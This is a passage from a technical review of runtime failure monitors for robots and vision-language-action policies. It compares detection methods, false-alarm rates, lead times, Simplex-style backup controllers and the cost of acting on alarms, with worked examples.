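Disagreement is harder to measure because a policy can have several good options. Suppose ten sampled movements pass an obstacle, five of them 10 centimetres to the left and five 10 centimetres to the right. Their variance is 100 cm², although both routes work. If the samples are instead spread evenly between those two positions, some head straight for the obstacle, yet the variance is only about 41 cm². FIPER therefore sorts the sampled positions into bins and calculates their entropy, a measure of how widely they are scattered over the bins. The entropy is ln 2, or 0.7, for the two working routes and ln 10, or 2.3, for the evenly spread samples if each has its own bin.

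FIPER then adds up each score over a sliding window. When the researchers used only the latest time step, isolated odd moments set off many false alarms. Adding up scores from the start of the run led to late alarms. Failed runs usually last longer than successful ones, which alone makes their totals higher.

An alarm requires both scores to exceed their thresholds. A block of an unusual size is unfamiliar, but the policy may still produce a clear plan for it. Three blocks that the robot can stack in any order may produce some disagreement even in a familiar scene. The researchers tested this rule against one that requires only one score to exceed its threshold, with three ways of setting the thresholds. Two of the three use conformal prediction, which derives a threshold from past successful runs and limits false alarms if new runs resemble them.

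| Rule | Type of threshold | Failures detected | False alarms in successful runs | Average detection time (share of allowed time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores | simple time-varying | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |
| Both scores | conformal band | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Both scores | conformal constant | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Either score | simple time-varying | 100% | 95% | 0.02 |
| Either score | conformal band | 98% | 82% | 0.08 |
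| Either score | conformal constant | 93% | 57% | 0.20 |

With the simple threshold, the "either" rule flags nearly every run almost at once, so its perfect detection rate is worthless. Requiring both scores helps a great deal, but a false alarm in 35% of successful runs is still a lot. If a policy fails in one run out of ten, 100 runs would produce about nine real alarms and 31 or 32 false ones.

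The researchers set the thresholds for nominal false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%. Even the conformal versions exceeded that range, at least partly because many test runs used altered blocks, ropes and starting positions that were absent from the calibration runs. The researchers also chose each method's window length and threshold type by its results in the same five environments, so the figures would probably be somewhat worse on new tasks.

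FIPER's balanced accuracy varied widely between tasks. This measure is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs that raise no alarm, so guessing scores 0.5. FIPER scored 0.66 when a simulated arm sorted blocks, 0.85 when a real one folded a rope into a pretzel and 0.96 when a real mobile robot pushed a chair. Systems with the same balanced accuracy can have very different false-alarm rates. In the table, the version that detects 91% of failures with 35% false alarms and the one that detects 72% with 16% both score 0.78.

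### Finding the moment of failure from the outcome alone

FIPER was tested on policies that each perform a single task. A VLA can receive new instructions, and recording successes for each one is impractical. The monitor in *SAFE* learns from successful and failed runs on several tasks and then has to work on others. The idea came from a plot of one VLA's internal features, in which failed runs from different tasks gathered in the same region.

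On new simulated tasks, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run had a higher peak score than a randomly chosen successful one was 0.78, against 0.74 for the best alternative method. The 0.78 is close to the 0.76 for propellers with 15% damage, and by the same rough calculation, a threshold that stops 5% of successful runs would catch only about 29% of failures. The advantage over other methods is an average, and for two of the four combinations of policy and benchmark, at least one other method did better on new tasks.

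*SAFE* trains on outcomes alone, so every moment of a failed run counts as failing, including the perfectly good reach before the arm dropped the pot. This is the labelling problem of the fall predictor again, without an impact to count back from. Park and colleagues address it in their monitor, Hide-and-Seek, by comparing only the highest score in a failed run with the highest score in a successful one. The training penalty is

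max(0, m − highest score in the failed run + highest score in the successful run),

where m is the desired gap. With m = 1 and peaks of 0.7 and 0.4, the penalty is 0.7. Training reduces it by raising the failed run's peak and lowering the successful run's, without anyone marking when the failure began. A second penalty treats the sharpest rise in a failed run's score as the onset of failure and pushes the average score after it above the average before it. Compared with giving every time step the same label, this raised balanced accuracy by about 19 percentage points.

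To check the timing of the alarms, Park and colleagues used GPT-5.2, a multimodal AI model, to mark when failure began in videos. Separately, four researchers agreed with its markings in 91% of their ratings. On average, Hide-and-Seek raised its alarm before failure began, by 2% to 8% of the run's length. The version of *SAFE* that adds up its scores over time was late in three of four comparisons, by as much as 27%. In a 30-second run, Hide-and-Seek's alarm would come 0.6 to 2.3 seconds before failure began, and *SAFE*'s up to 8 seconds after. The delay fits what Römer and colleagues found about accumulated scores.

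In the real-robot failures that *SAFE* illustrates, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper. An alarm this late can still be useful if it stops the arm in time to keep it from spilling something or pushing an object off the table.

Hide-and-Seek's accuracy also depends on a generous allowance for false alarms. Park and colleagues average their results over thresholds meant to stop at most 15%, 20% or 25% of successful runs, and these limits hold only approximately on new tasks. Averaged this way, balanced accuracy on new simulated tasks was 0.83 and 0.89 for two VLAs on one benchmark and 0.71 for a third VLA on another. It was higher on the real arm, at 0.91 for tasks with cubes and 0.97 for kitchen tasks.

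The score can also help the robot choose its movements. In simulations by Park and colleagues, the robot generated several action chunks at each step and carried out the one with the lowest failure score. The success rate rose from 83.4% to 87.4%.

### Cheaper and more portable monitors

*VLA-FAIL* (2026) requires neither failed runs nor several action samples. Its monitor measures how far the VLA's last-layer features lie from their usual range and how well each action chunk agrees with the previous one, allowing for the speed of the movement. Unlike FIPER, it raises an alarm when either score exceeds its threshold. This rule can catch failures that appear in only one score, but it also combines the false alarms from both. If each score alone stops 5% of successful runs, the two together could stop up to 10%, so each threshold has to be higher. FIPER's poor results with the "either" rule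 may not apply to *VLA-FAIL*, because the scores are different.

The monitor in *Foresight* (2026) uses a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will develop given the robot's actions, and a detector trained on whole runs labelled only as successes or failures. It doesn't need access to the policy's internals, which helps when a manufacturer keeps them secret. It works particularly well on longer tasks. The world model takes time to run, and the paper names this delay as an obstacle to running it on the robot itself and to using it for fast movements.

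| Monitor | Signal | Needs failed runs | Simulated tests | Real-robot tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER | unfamiliar scene and scattered actions | no | 3 tasks | 2 tasks |
| *SAFE* | VLA's internal features | yes | 2 benchmarks | 13 tasks, 780 runs |
| Hide-and-Seek | VLA's internal features | yes | 2 benchmarks | 8 tasks, 320 runs |
| *VLA-FAIL* | unusual features or inconsistent actions | no | manipulation tasks | manipulation tasks |
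| *Foresight* | predicted development of the scene | yes | 3 benchmarks | yes |

The real-robot results for FIPER, *SAFE* and Hide-and-Seek come from scoring collected runs, not from alarms that interrupted the robot. They measure detection, and accurate detection does not guarantee that stopping the robot is worthwhile.

### Why the published rates cannot be ranked

The fall predictor's false-alarm rate of 0.06% is per state, while FIPER's 35% is per run, and a single false alarm is enough for a run to count. The gap between them therefore doesn't show that falls are easier to predict. If a successful run has 200 steps and each has an independent 0.2% chance of a false alarm, about a third of such runs will contain at least one. The same monitor's false-alarm rate would then be 0.2% per step or 33% per run.

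Such conversions are unreliable because real errors cluster. The fall predictor's 108 errors per hour of stable walking average 1.8 a minute. If the errors were independent, 83% of one-minute walks would contain at least one, but if they came in bursts of 30, only about 6% would.

The papers also measure timing differently. The fall predictor's lead time ends when the robot hits the ground, while Prabhakaran and Grizzle's ends when its centre of mass drops below a set height. FIPER's detection time is a share of the time allowed for the task, and Park and colleagues measure from the onset of the mistake. *SAFE* counts a missed failure as an alarm at the end of the run. Römer and colleagues and Park and colleagues average only over the failures they detected, so a monitor that catches only failures with early, obvious signs can appear faster than one that also catches difficult ones.

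## What should happen when the alarm sounds, and how much time does it take?

How much lead time an alarm must give depends on the response. A lead time of 0.4 seconds is ample for a new motor command, which takes milliseconds, but can be too short for a person, who may take many seconds to respond.

### Adding up the time

Suppose a delivery robot drives at 2 metres per second and can brake at 2 m/s². The brakes take hold 0.3 seconds after an alarm, and the robot covers 0.6 metres in that time. It then needs another v²/2a = 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 metre to stop. In total, stopping takes 1.6 metres and 1.3 seconds. At 4 metres per second it would take 5.2 metres, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

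In general, an alarm comes in time if

computation + communication + decision + physical response < lead time.

Detection delay, the time a monitor takes to collect enough evidence, also uses up warning time, but before the alarm sounds. Published lead times exclude it because they start at the alarm. All five delays have to fit between the first measurable sign of trouble and the loss of control. The deadline can be even earlier than the loss of control, because each intervention has a recoverability horizon, the last moment at which it can still rescue the task with a stated probability.

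Stopping takes much longer when a person has to respond to the alarm. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of how drivers take over from automated cars, gives an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers, the averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Drivers respond faster when the situation is urgent and more slowly when they are busy with a demanding task. If the delivery robot had to wait 2.72 seconds for someone to press a stop button, it would need 7 metres to stop instead of 1.6.

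Designers have to allow for the many drivers who are slower than average to respond. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a driving-simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology in which the warning came 7 seconds, or about 194 metres, before a collision at 100 km/h.

These drivers were all in the car, whereas a remote operator first has to connect to the vehicle and work out from a screen what has happened, so remote takeovers probably take longer than 2.72 seconds. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a process, based on expert interviews, that does not depend on a fast response. The vehicle begins a minimal-risk manoeuvre while it notifies the operator, who typically takes over once it has stopped.

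A drone that is losing control needs an automatic response, because a person would take too long. C-BeFore gives 0.44 seconds of warning on the smallest Delft drone, which is shorter than even the fastest average human response time in the review. That drone's control loop runs 4,000 times a second, so it can make about 1,760 corrections during the warning. Van Beers and colleagues consider this enough to prevent the loss of control, although they have not tested an intervention. On the larger CineGo, three-quarters of the alarms came while the drone was tilted less than 50 degrees, well within its normal range. In those cases, a backup controller would take over at a manageable angle, though the drone might be spinning much faster than usual.

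### From recording data to calling a person

The interventions below are listed roughly from mild to severe, with the call to a person last. The figures for the delivery robot assume the same 0.3-second delay and braking as before.

| Intervention | Lead time needed | Certainty needed |
|---|---|---|
| Record data | none, if the robot always keeps the last few seconds | very little |
| Slow down or widen margins | 0.8 s for the delivery robot to halve its speed | little |
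| Switch to a backup controller | from a few control cycles to about a second | moderate, or more if the backup cannot finish the task |
| Stop or land | 1.3 s for the delivery robot to stop, 10 s for a drone to descend 20 m at 2 m/s | fairly high |
| Take a protective posture | about 0.4 s for the Unitree G1 humanoid | near certainty that the robot will fall |
| Call a person | several seconds, or no limit if the robot is already safe | enough to justify the interruption |

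Recording is worthwhile at almost any score because it does not disturb the task and gives engineers data they can later use to adjust the threshold. Slowing to 1 metre per second also makes the next decision easier, because the delivery robot can then stop within 0.55 metres, about a third of the distance it needed before. An early, uncertain alarm can therefore be useful even if it justifies only a small change in speed.

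Some robots can't use milder interventions such as slowing down or pausing. A humanoid halfway through a flip cannot slow down, and one that freezes in mid-stride may fall. A robot arm with a learned policy can usually pause, unless it is pouring something or holding a load that could slip. Slowing down can be enough for a drone with a damaged propeller, because hovering demands less of it than flying a fast figure-of-eight.

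More severe interventions don't always need more lead time. A robot can begin a protective fall when it is too late to restore balance, but a false alarm would then make a stable robot fall. The robot should therefore begin one only when a fall is almost certain. If a monitor gives both early and late warnings, each can trigger a different intervention.

### Why switching off the power can make things worse

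A wheeled robot that has stopped on level ground can stay there without power, but a drone whose motors stop at a height of 20 metres falls for about 2 seconds and hits the ground at roughly 70 km/h. Cutting the power might still be the lesser harm if a drone in a flyaway is above empty ground and about to enter busy airspace.

A standing humanoid also needs its motors, because it balances through constant corrections. In the simulated falls in *SafeFall*, the rate of contact with the head or hands was 56% in damping mode, which leaves the robot almost limp, compared with 0.7% under the protective policy. Holding a stiff standing pose led to a contact rate of 82% and about the same peak contact force as damping mode. Damping mode is not a complete power cut, so these figures only suggest what a power cut would do. The protective policy works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, and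 a fall on stairs can do more damage.

A safe state therefore has to be one the robot can maintain. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives standing still as an example for ground vehicles. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in midair, but it can circle in a safe place. For a humanoid, the equivalent might be sitting or lying down in a controlled way before the power goes off. A controller has to keep working until the robot reaches such a state.

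### The Simplex architecture and its switching boundary

The Simplex architecture combines a complex controller that performs well but is hard to verify, a simpler backup controller, and a decision module that uses a rule to choose between them. The complex controller can be a neural network or a human pilot, because the decision module does not depend on how it works. Run-time assurance is the broader term for systems that check a controller's commands during operation and alter unsafe ones.

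The decision module lets the complex controller continue as long as the backup could still recover. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything but can no longer brake in time.

For the delivery robot, the backup is simply its brakes. If an obstacle is d metres ahead and the robot's speed is v, it can stop in time only if

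d > 0.3v + v²/4.

The boundary is at 0.55 metres when the robot moves at 1 metre per second, 1.6 metres at 2 metres per second and 3.15 metres at 3. With brakes twice as strong, the robot moving at 2 metres per second could continue until it was 1.1 metres away. A better backup therefore lets the complex controller work undisturbed for longer.

The decision module has to act slightly before the boundary because it checks only at intervals. If it checks ten times a second, a robot moving at 2 metres per second can cover 0.2 metres between checks, so the switch has to come at 1.8 metres. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common technique for this, in which designers shrink the set of recoverable states by the maximum rate of change of the state multiplied by the time between checks. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) explains another method,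 which is to check whether the robot would stay safe if the complex controller ran for one more interval and the backup then took over.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues tested such a rule on a real wheeled robot in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026). The robot had to stay within 1 metre of its planned path, as it would when delivering parcels along a pavement. Its backup was a simple steering rule that aimed for a point further along the path.

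Before the robot drove, the researchers calculated the sideways offsets and headings from which the backup could return to the path without breaking the limit. Their program took a box of starting states and calculated everywhere they could lead over 3.5 seconds. If every state stayed within the limit and came back close to the path, the program kept the box. Otherwise, it split the box and tried again. This took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the backup. The result depends on how sharply the path bends, so the program repeated the calculation for different curvatures. The decision module uses only the results for the curvatures that lie ahead.

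Every 0.05 seconds while the robot drives, the decision module predicts where the complex controller's command would take it. If the predicted state lies outside the recoverable region, the backup takes over. With a perfect model, looking one step ahead was enough. In 4,000 simulated runs, the researchers reversed the steering for three seconds, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from its path. They then repeated the test in a more realistic simulation that included wheel slip, and on the real robot.

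| Look-ahead | Largest deviation, realistic simulation | Largest deviation, real robot | Violations of the limit, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 3.28 m | 11.44 m | 27 in 48 interventions |
| 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 2.31 m | 36 in 58 interventions |
| 0.5 s | 0.89 m | 1.11 m | 3 in 129 interventions |
| 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.68 m | 0 in 70 interventions |

The real robot needed a look-ahead fifteen times as long as the perfect model indicated, because the model left out effects such as wheel slip and slow motor response. All three violations at 0.5 seconds happened in tests with two backups, when the decision module switched to the faster backup. The last row shows no violations, but the true rate could still be as high as about 4%.

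Computing a decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.1 at worst, well within the 50 available. In a further test, a neural network trained on human driving steered the robot around an urban track with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds. Over three runs, the robot strayed at most 0.41 metres. The backup intervened about once per run, for roughly a second at most, not counting activations at the start and end of the track, which the researchers excluded.

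### What the backup has to be able to do

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. A worn propeller is a harder problem because the backup has to fly with it too. The stored boundary is then too wide, so a rise in AC1 would be a good reason to switch earlier. The choice of backup also matters, because one that relied heavily on the accelerometer would be affected by the same vibration as the main controller.

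Verifying a backup in advance can be difficult, especially if it is itself a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this step. The robot keeps the last plan that the decision module has checked all the way to a safe state. If the backup fails to produce a new safe plan, the robot follows the old one. In one case study, the architecture provably prevented collisions within groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks, even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands. However, the checks take computing time, and Jäger and colleagues warn that they may miss their deadline on a robot's own computer.

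ASTM's aviation standard F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers run-time assurance as an alternative to proving at the design stage that a complex function is safe. This allows manufacturers to use functions that weren't developed to traditional aerospace standards, including off-the-shelf products. The parts of the run-time assurance system must still meet the level of assurance that a safety assessment requires, according to AI Standards Hub's entry for the standard. Most of the proof of safety therefore has to cover the parts that supervise the complex controller rather than the controller itself.

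The standard also provides for several recovery functions, such as avoiding other aircraft, avoiding the ground and staying out of no-fly zones. These can conflict. If the decision module deals with the ground first, as a human pilot would, the aircraft may enter a no-fly zone. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, discusses the thinking behind the standard's second revision. It was written when the standard's title still referred to unmanned aircraft, while the 2021 title refers to aircraft systems in general.

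### Confirming an alarm

A second check can remove many false alarms before the robot does anything drastic. In the earlier fleet example, the monitor caught 95 of 100 losses of control and raised 4,995 false alarms. Suppose a slower second test confirms 90% of the real alarms and rejects 90% of the false ones. That leaves about 86 real alarms and 500 false ones, so the share of real alarms rises from 1.9% to 14.6%. However, the second test delays the response and misses about ten of the losses of control that the monitor caught. The improvement would be smaller if the same faulty sensor caused errors in both tests.

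*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* describes a two-stage system for mobile robots. The first stage compares each measurement with what the robot's model predicted and calculates a surprise index, the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one observed. If the prediction follows a bell curve, a measurement two standard deviations from the mean has an index of about 0.05. An index below a chosen threshold triggers the second stage, which simulates the rest of the task many times and then reports the robot's confidence to a supervisor on a scale from "very bad" to "very good".

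False alarms in the first stage are acceptable because they use only computing time, but they can be frequent. With a threshold of 0.05 and ten independent checks a second, the first stage would trigger about once every two seconds even if the model were perfect.

A simpler safeguard is to require the score to stay above the threshold for several checks in a row. Jäger and colleagues saw a false activation that lasted a single 0.05-second cycle, after new path planning made the estimated curvature jump. Requiring two consecutive cycles would have prevented it. The robot would then respond to every real danger one cycle later, so its look-ahead would have to be 0.05 seconds longer to keep the same margin. For the humanoid's fall predictor, which runs 50 times a second, requiring ten consecutive detections would use up 0.18 of its 0.41 seconds of warning.

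### Ending an alarm

If the score hovers around the threshold, the robot can switch back and forth between controllers. This chattering can wear out motors and interrupt the task. With a single threshold of 0.88, scores of 0.87, 0.89, 0.87 and 0.90 would turn the alarm on, off and on again. Hysteresis prevents this by using a lower threshold for switching off. If that were 0.70, the alarm would come on at 0.89 and stay on.

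Jäger and colleagues tested a robot whose rules include this separation. The backup takes over at the edge of a large recoverable region and hands back control only when the robot is inside a much smaller region near the path. Adding a hysteresis margin on top of this had no systematic effect on how far the robot strayed.

A latched alarm stays active until a separate release condition is met, such as a fixed time, a particular position or a decision by a person. An unlatched alarm ends as soon as the danger sign disappears, which can be misleading because the fault may remain. In the Delft tests, a drone with a 14.5% loss of thrust had a raised AC1 when it flew a figure-of-eight but not when it hovered. If such a drone slowed to a hover in response to an alarm, its score would return to normal although the propeller was still damaged. An unlatched alarm would then end, and the drone would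 resume its manoeuvre and trigger the alarm again.

Who may reset an alarm should therefore depend on its likely cause. If the robot slowed down because of a gust, it can reasonably reset the alarm itself, perhaps with a limit on how often it may do so before a person has to. After a stop with no known cause, a person should look at the recorded data before restarting the robot, because a restart without any check gives little protection. After a hard fall or a suspected broken propeller, someone should inspect the robot in person, since a remote operator can't do this through a camera.

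### Acting first or asking first

The case for automatic action is strongest when a person could not respond in time, or at all. In 2016, for example, Auto GCAS, an automatic system for avoiding collisions with the ground, recovered an F-16 whose pilot had passed out. The automatic response has to be safe in the situation, and Hobbs and colleagues describe two additional monitors for this purpose. One stops the system from acting on a failed or outdated sensor signal. The other blocks manoeuvres that would be dangerous at that moment, for example while two robots are physically connected.

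Asking a person first makes more sense if the robot can safely wait and the person is likely to have information that the robot lacks. A robot arm can hold still while someone checks whether it has missed the cup. In a search-and-rescue mission, the example used in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment*, a supervisor might rather steer a struggling robot by hand than have it abandon the search. Asking may not be worth the interruption if most alarms are false.

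Many robots can first take a mild action that gains time and then ask an operator what to do. The delivery robot could slow to 1 metre per second at the first alarm, notify an operator and stop by itself if no answer came within five seconds. It would travel about 5 metres while it waited. If its path were clear for only 3 metres, it would have to stop before asking.

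## What does a false alarm cost when the robot acts on it by itself?

A robot that acts on alarms by itself also acts on false ones. If the delivery robot slows from 2 metres per second to 1 for 10 metres, it loses 5 seconds. If it stops and waits for an operator, it may lose minutes and block a pavement or a road. A robot arm that lets go of a cup halfway to the shelf has to start the task again. Repeated hard stops wear brakes and gearboxes. The intervention can also create a new danger, for example when a stable humanoid begins a protective fall or a car brakes sharply in front of a motorcyclist.

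Acting on alarms helps only if the correct ones do more good than the false ones do harm. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) works out this balance for two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, each controlling a simulated robot arm.

### Replaying the same moment with different responses

As Ju and colleagues did with humanoid flips, the researchers used a simulator to return to the same moment many times and try different responses. They recorded 1,562 runs on manipulation tasks, of which 262 failed, and saved the complete state of the robot and its policy every 8 or 10 time steps. They started 128,340 new branches from 10,083 of these saved moments. The main tests gave each VLA 481 altered versions of the tasks, some with added sensor noise.

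In some branches, the policy continued. In others, the arm first followed a fixed recovery script. It froze for 8 steps, lowered and opened its gripper if the last command had been to close it, pulled back and paused. The policy then took over again. The script took 20 or 30 steps, which counted toward the limit of 220 steps per run. A branch from step 100 therefore had 120 steps left.

Small random disturbances to the arm's movements made the branches differ. The researchers ran four branches for each response, or 16 where the result was close, and used a cautious estimate of the success rate instead of the raw fraction. With only four branches, it would take three successes to put this estimate above one half. They called a moment recoverable if the estimate was at least 0.5, and took the last such moment in a run as the run's recoverability horizon.

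All this relies on the simulator restoring each moment correctly. In 3,000 test replays, the arm's joints followed the recorded movement exactly every time.

### How many failures could still be rescued

OpenVLA-OFT failed in 66 of its 481 runs on the altered tasks. Fourteen of the failed runs contained at least one moment from which continuing would have succeeded at least half the time, and the other 52 contained none. The 14 failures were partly bad luck, because slightly different movements from the same state often worked. Allowing the recovery script as well raised the number of recoverable failures to 34, but neither continuing nor the script could rescue the other 32.

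The script did not help everywhere.

| Policy and tasks | Failures | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable with the script alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, altered tasks | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, altered tasks | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT with moderate added noise | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT with strong added noise | 87 | 51 | 41 |

In the last two rows, the researchers weakened the policy by disturbing its movements. Many of those runs probably failed because of the disturbance rather than a bad plan, so continuing often worked. In those cases, the script used up 20 or 30 steps and could make the arm drop an object it was already holding correctly. Even a correct alarm can therefore make things worse if it triggers the wrong intervention.

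On the altered tasks, the script also gave OpenVLA-OFT more time. In 13 failures with a horizon under both responses, the script moved the horizon later by a median of 40 steps, although it moved it earlier in two. The benefit did not depend on lucky disturbances. In the 61 failures that the researchers could replay without disturbances, continuing never succeeded, but 31 still had moments from which the script could recover.

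The horizon also depends on the deadline. For π0.5, the researchers gave each branch a fresh time allowance as long as a typical successful run. For failures that had a horizon under both time limits, this moved it later by a median of 30 steps. It also changed the classification of 29 of the 55 failures. A robot with no fixed deadline might therefore have more time to recover than these results suggest.

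### Late alarms and the random-alarm comparison

For OpenVLA-OFT on the altered tasks, the median horizon for continuing was step 44 of 220. That was about 7 steps after the arm first tried to grasp something. In runs where the arm later dropped an object, it was about 34 steps before the drop, so a person watching might not have seen anything wrong yet.

Every monitor in the study raised its alarm after the horizon for continuing in more than half of the failures that had both an alarm and a horizon. One simple monitor counted how long it had been since the gripper last moved more than a centimetre between two checks. In the failures it detected, its alarm came at step 133 on average.

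An alarm at a random moment would often be late too. If the horizon is at step 60, for example, 160 of the 220 steps come after it, so a random alarm has a 73% chance of being late. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that random alarms came after the horizon in about 73% of the recoverable OpenVLA-OFT failures. On the altered tasks, the timing of a monitor modelled on *SAFE* was no different from random by this measure. The alarms were therefore late mainly because these runs went wrong early. Their lateness isn't evidence that the monitors were unusually slow to detect failures, although timing no better than chance is still a weakness.

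An alarm after the horizon can still save time by ending a hopeless attempt.

### The break-even false-alarm rate

Suppose the robot responds to every alarm by stopping, resetting the scene and starting again. A false alarm then interrupts a run that would have succeeded, adding a reset and a new attempt, which may fail. A correct alarm saves only the time left in the run, because the robot would have needed a reset after the failure anyway.

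Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measure all costs in resets and assume that a typical successful run takes as much time as a tenth of a reset is worth. The false-alarm rate at which the monitor neither saves nor loses anything, with their symbols simplified, is

f* = [p / (1 − p)] × d × c(T − t) / [1 − c(S − u) + C].

The values for OpenVLA-OFT and the monitor that counts steps without progress are as follows.

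| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | share of runs that fail | 0.1372 |
| d | share of failures in which the monitor raises an alarm | 0.879 |
| c | cost of one time step, in resets | 0.1/97 ≈ 0.00103 |
| T | length of a failed run | 220 steps |
| t | average time of an alarm in a failed run | step 133 |
| S | average length that the falsely stopped runs would have had | 116 steps |
| u | average time of a false alarm | step 61.9 |
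| C | cost per completed task without a monitor, in resets | 0.2972 |

The first factor, p/(1 − p), is the number of failures per success, which is 0.159. An alarm in a failed run saves 220 − 133 = 87 steps, equivalent to 0.0897 resets. The monitor catches 87.9% of failures, so the average saving per failure is 0.0788 resets.

The denominator is the cost of one false alarm. It starts with one reset. The stopped run no longer needs its last 54 steps, which saves 0.056 resets. Completing the task from the beginning then costs another 0.297, a figure that includes the chance of further failures. The total is about 1.241 resets, so

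f* = 0.159 × 0.0788 / 1.241 ≈ 1.01%.

The monitor stopped 7.25% of successful runs. In 1,000 attempts, 137 would fail and 863 would succeed. At the measured rates, the monitor would catch about 121 of the failures, saving 10.8 resets' worth of time. It would also stop about 63 runs that would have succeeded, losing 77.7 resets' worth of time, so each false alarm cancels the time saved by nearly 14 correct ones.

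The monitor added 0.0835 resets per completed task (95% confidence interval 0.029 to 0.139), an increase of about 28% compared with no monitor. For π0.5, the same kind of monitor raised an alarm in only 52% of failures. It stopped 7.04% of successful runs, well above its break-even rate of 0.45%.

Better detection of failures would make more false alarms tolerable, but only up to a limit. An ideal detector that recognized every failure at step 0 would save the full 220 steps, or 0.227 resets, per failure. Under these assumptions, stopping would still be worthwhile if false alarms ended at most 2.78% to 3.32% of successful runs with OpenVLA-OFT, or 2.02% to 2.39% with π0.5. The exact limit depends on when the false alarms come and how long the stopped runs would have lasted.

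These limits depend heavily on how much a reset counts compared with time. The researchers repeated the calculation with a typical successful run counted as half a reset instead of a tenth, and the monitor still added 0.0551 resets per completed task. By the same formula, it would break even only if such a run counted as about 1.3 resets, which would make a reset less of a burden than doing the task once. This could be true of a robot that only has to move its arm back to the starting position, but probably not of one that needs a person to put the objects back.

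### Nominal and realised false-alarm rates

The researchers set the threshold so that the monitor would stop 5% of successful runs in the data used to choose it. This 5% target is the nominal false-alarm rate. The harm from false alarms depends on the realised rate, which is the share of successful runs that the monitor stops in new data.

OpenVLA-OFT had 415 successful runs on the altered tasks, and the researchers tested on only part of the data, so the difference between 5% and 7.25% may be partly chance. But even a monitor that met the 5% target exactly would have stopped about five times the acceptable number of good runs, so the target was too high for this intervention whether or not the calibration worked.

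The monitor modelled on *SAFE* was poorly calibrated. With the same 5% target, it stopped an average of 26.5% of successful runs across three training runs. It was tested on tasks held out from its training, while the simpler monitors were tested on new runs of familiar tasks, which may explain much of the gap. It ranked failures above successes well, but a good ranking does not determine where to set the threshold.

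| Monitor | Policy | Realised false-alarm rate | Added cost per completed task, in resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps without progress | OpenVLA-OFT | 7.25% | 0.084 |
| Jerky commands | OpenVLA-OFT | not reported | 0.056 |
| Modelled on *SAFE* | OpenVLA-OFT | 26.5% | 0.499 |
| Stop every run at step 168 | OpenVLA-OFT | not reported | 0.004 |
| Jerky commands | π0.5 | not reported | 0.070 |
| Disagreement among sampled actions | π0.5 | 2.3% | 0.024 |

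The least harmful alarm is a clock that takes no measurements from the robot. It works fairly well because successful runs typically finished in about 97 steps, while every failure lasted until step 220. The confidence interval for the harm it adds includes zero, so it may do no harm, but it has not been shown to help.

The last row shows why a low false-alarm rate isn't enough. The monitor's rate of 2.3% was within the range that an ideal detector could tolerate with π0.5. But a real monitor misses some failures and takes time to detect the rest, so it saves less and can tolerate fewer false alarms.

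None of the 15 combinations of monitor and test set had a reliably lower cost than having no monitor, although most of the monitors did well on the usual measures of detection quality. The researchers applied five such measures to each combination, and the monitor did better than the reference in 61 of the 75 cases. Some of the good detection scores were also misleading, because run length alone separated failures from successes perfectly. Over whole runs, the monitor for steps without progress had a 0.979 probability of scoring a random failure above a random success. That probability fell to 0.637 when the comparison covered only the early part of each run; guessing would give 0.5.

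### Frequent failures and gentler interventions

Stopping is more likely to be worthwhile when failures are common. At a failure rate of 13.7%, there are 0.16 failures for each success, and at 58% there are 1.38. With strong added noise, OpenVLA-OFT failed in 58% of runs, and the false-alarm limit for an ideal detector rose to around 10%. The limit rose proportionally less than the failures did, because the new attempt after a false alarm is also more likely to fail.

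Under these conditions, the monitor modelled on *SAFE* reduced resets per completed task in three of six tests with the weakened policy. The largest reduction was 0.043, in a test where 34% of runs failed. The simpler monitor, which tracks steps without progress, still added 0.261 resets per task at the 58% failure rate. It stopped 9.68% of successful runs, roughly the most an ideal detector could stop without increasing resets overall.

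A monitor might therefore be useful while a robot is learning a new task but not once the robot is reliable. The alarm threshold would then have to change as the policy improved.

A gentler intervention also makes false alarms less harmful. When the alarm triggered the recovery script instead of a full reset, the harm added by the monitors fell by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4. In a run that was going well, the script uses up a few dozen steps and may make the robot drop an object, but the attempt can continue. Even so, on the altered tasks, no monitor reliably did better than leaving the policy alone.

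The researchers then chose the thresholds to minimise cost instead of aiming for a 5% false-alarm rate. In five of the eight combinations of monitor and intervention, the best threshold was so high that no alarm sounded in the test runs. Of the other three, the best saved 0.0058 resets per task, with a confidence interval from a saving of 0.020 to a loss of 0.014.

### When a missed failure breaks something

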